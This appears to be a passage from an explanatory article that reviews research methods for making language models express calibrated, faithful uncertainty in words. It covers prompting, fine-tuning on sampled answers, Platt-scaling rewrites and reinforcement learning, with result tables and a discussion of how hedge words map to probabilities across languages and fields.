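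*MetaFaith* also tested three existing techniques for matching confidence to accuracy, each on four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which corrects a model's confidence with a single adjustable setting, raised faithfulness in 8 of the 16 tests and lowered it in 5. The other two techniques cut faithfulness to between 0.10 and 0.29 in every test, so some ways of matching confidence to accuracy can evidently harm faithfulness. These scores are surprisingly low, since the models could have scored about 0.5 by not hedging at all.

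### Training a model on its own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, change the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, would treat the Kenya question as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the model. Seven say 1964 and three say 1963.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This gives 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 for each 1964 and 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 for each 1963.
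3. Look up a matching hedge in a fixed table. "Likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, and "unlikely" covers 0.20 to 0.30.
4. Rewrite the answers. Seven become "It is likely that Kenya became independent in 1964", and three become "It is unlikely that Kenya became independent in 1963".
5. Train the model on all ten sentences, together with those from thousands of other questions.

Keeping all ten sentences teaches the model to add hedges without making it favour either date. Because the method works without known correct answers, it can teach a model to call the right answer unlikely.

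The team trained three small open models on their own answers to 5,654 PopQA questions. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. These are the results for the largest, OLMo 2 13B:

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness, original model asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
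| Faithfulness after tuning | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, original model | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy after tuning | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

The gains carried over almost fully to two question sets that the model hadn't trained on. Both also consist of short factual questions, so the method remains untested on long answers and conversations. A simpler version, which adds a sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, produced smaller gains.

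The tuned model's hedges are oddly worded. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. Most people would read this as a denial rather than a low-confidence guess. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would be much clearer. About 73% of the model's PopQA answers used "somewhat doubtful" or a weaker phrase, and 34% used "impossible".

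This also makes the accuracy figures less reassuring. The team counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so an answer that said "It is impossible that" followed by the right name would count. The small losses in accuracy show that the model still produced the right names, but not that its answers were still useful.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and edit its answers. Their aim is calibration. (They also use the word "faithfulness", but for how little a reader would be surprised to learn whether the answer is true.)

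Suppose a model answers the Kenya question 20 times and says 1964 in 14 of them. Its confidence is 70%, but on practice questions with known answers, 70% confidence has gone with being right only half the time. The method corrects for this with a standard formula called Platt scaling:

corrected confidence = σ(w × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the original confidence, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The practice questions determine w, which widens or narrows the differences in confidence between answers, and b, which raises or lowers confidence in all of them. With w = 1 and b = −0.85, 70% becomes 50%.

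The method then finds words that express 50% confidence. The team collected hedges from three leading models and had three small open models rate how confident each hedge sounds. The ratings vary, so each hedge has an average and a spread. The method shortlists 30 hedges with averages near the target, then picks the five whose spread fits best. Another model uses these to rewrite the answer, perhaps as "Kenya may have become independent in 1964".

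The team tested five open models on three datasets, using 30% of each dataset for practice and the rest for testing. With repeated answers as the source of confidence, the method reduced calibration error by these percentages on average:

| Practice questions from | Tested on MMLU (academic subjects) | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | Tested on TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
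| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Corrections learned on one dataset helped on the others, and the correction learned on TruthfulQA worked better on MMLU than the one learned on MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset with only a weak bias gives the method little to learn from, so a stronger correction from another dataset can work better if both biases are in the same direction. If the model was underconfident on some questions, a correction learned from overconfident answers would make it more underconfident on them.

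Calibration error also falls when an overconfident model sounds less sure of everything, which wouldn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. But the choice of hedges does seem to matter, because calibration was worse when the team gave the rewriting model the numerical target without the list of hedges. Rewriting is meant to leave the answer itself unchanged, and it preserved the content about as well with the list as without it. The main drawback is the extra computation, because every question needs 20 answers and a rewrite, while Eikema's method does its sampling once, before training.

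*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback* combines training with rewriting. The model first learns to attach a number to each sentence that matches how consistently it makes the claim. Another model then turns the numbers into hedges. During training, the model also predicts what share of its numbers will match. If a response's numbers are more faithful than average, training gives that faithfulness a larger weight when the prediction was accurate:

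weight = 2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 80% and the actual share is 60%, the weight is 1.96, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Moderate self-assessment errors therefore barely change the weight. The paper nevertheless reports results up to 63% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on a single dataset improved faithfulness across ten tasks without reducing accuracy. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest rival method in 96% of comparisons on average.

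### Whose scale turns confidence into words

Every one of these methods depends on someone's idea of what "likely" means:

| Method | Source of the scale | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith | The model's own usage, guided by examples in the prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | A published summary of how people read such phrases | GPT-5, with examples from the same scale |
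| Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration | Ratings by three small models | The same three models |

Using the same scale for training and judging can hide misunderstandings. Eikema and colleagues replaced their hedges with another set, including "maybe", "good chance" and "definite", and changed the judge's examples to match. The tuned model scored 0.80, slightly higher than before. This shows that a model can learn a different set of hedges, but it doesn't show that readers would understand them. A scale on which "certain" meant 40% might also score well if the judge used it.

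Yeh's team checked their three models against human ratings, which makes the models a more credible substitute for human readers. But Belem's team found that models' readings of a hedge vary much less than people's, so the measured spread in readings of each hedge is probably too narrow.

An English scale may work worst in other languages at its two ends. In Terranova and colleagues' ratings, language accounted for roughly 39% of the variation for the least certain phrases and 36% for the most certain, but only 14% for moderate ones. Differences between the phrases themselves explain some of that. Eikema's tuned model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA answers, so translating its hedges directly would be especially risky.

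Replacing the scale is much easier with some methods than with others. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs new training sentences and another round of training for each language, while a rewriting method needs only a new list of hedges, as long as the rewriting model writes the language well. In Terranova's tests, scoring phrases by looking up similar ones in a rated list had about half the average error of the better of two models trained to score them. Native speakers still have to rate the list, and in that study they supplied about 5,000 judgements for seven languages.

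Specialised fields raise the same problem within English. In Eikema's table, "likely" means 55% to 70%, while the IPCC uses it for 66% to 100%. If a model tuned on that table summarised a climate report, "likely" could mean one thing in the report's findings and another in the model's own comments.

### A new habit or a better report

A model trained to hedge may only have learned a new habit, such as writing "unlikely" whenever a film is obscure. Yona and colleagues, who want hedges to reflect a model's actual uncertainty, call this a fundamental scientific risk.

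The *MetaFaith* team ran an experiment that bears on this. They removed the description of self-awareness from their instructions and kept the examples of hedges. The scores on PopQA, with ranges where prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude gave different results, were:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples plus self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
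| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced between half and four-fifths of the gain. The description of self-awareness increased it further, but possibly only by making the models hedge more, since uniform hedging can score 0.75 and none of these models scored higher.

The evidence from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is harder to explain as habit. Eikema and colleagues sampled several answers to the question of who directed *Anything Else*. When the tuned model answered Woody Allen, it called the answer "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely". When it named someone else, it called the answer "almost impossible". The question was the same each time, so its obscurity can't explain the difference. The model might still be judging how plausible a name looks beside a film title.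 That is closer to confidence, but it isn't quite a report of how often the model would give that answer.

The success on two other trivia sets is weaker evidence that the model learned something general, because a habit of hedging about obscure names would help there too. Liu and Cohan found that hedges change meaning between more varied tasks, such as school science and film trivia, and tuning on PopQA may not prevent that. The reinforcement learning results cover a wider range of tasks, so they are better evidence that a model can learn something general.

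The objection applies less to rewriting, because the hedge comes from measuring the model's answers and doesn't require the model to sense anything. A sceptic could accept such a hedge after testing it, much as they could accept a label added by the interface.

A model that hedges well may not keep doing so. Yona and colleagues point out that the sentences used in training stay the same while a model's knowledge changes. Eikema's method bases every hedge on the model's current answers, but if developers later taught the model that Kenya became independent in 1963, it would have to stop calling that date unlikely. Another round of preference training could also remove the hedges if raters still scored hedged answers lower.

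Researchers could test the objection by teaching a tuned model two sets of invented facts about equally obscure people. The training documents would state both sets in plain sentences, but the second set would contradict itself from one document to the next. A model that reports its own confidence should state the first set plainly and hedge the second, while one that has only learned to hedge about obscure people should hedge both sets equally.
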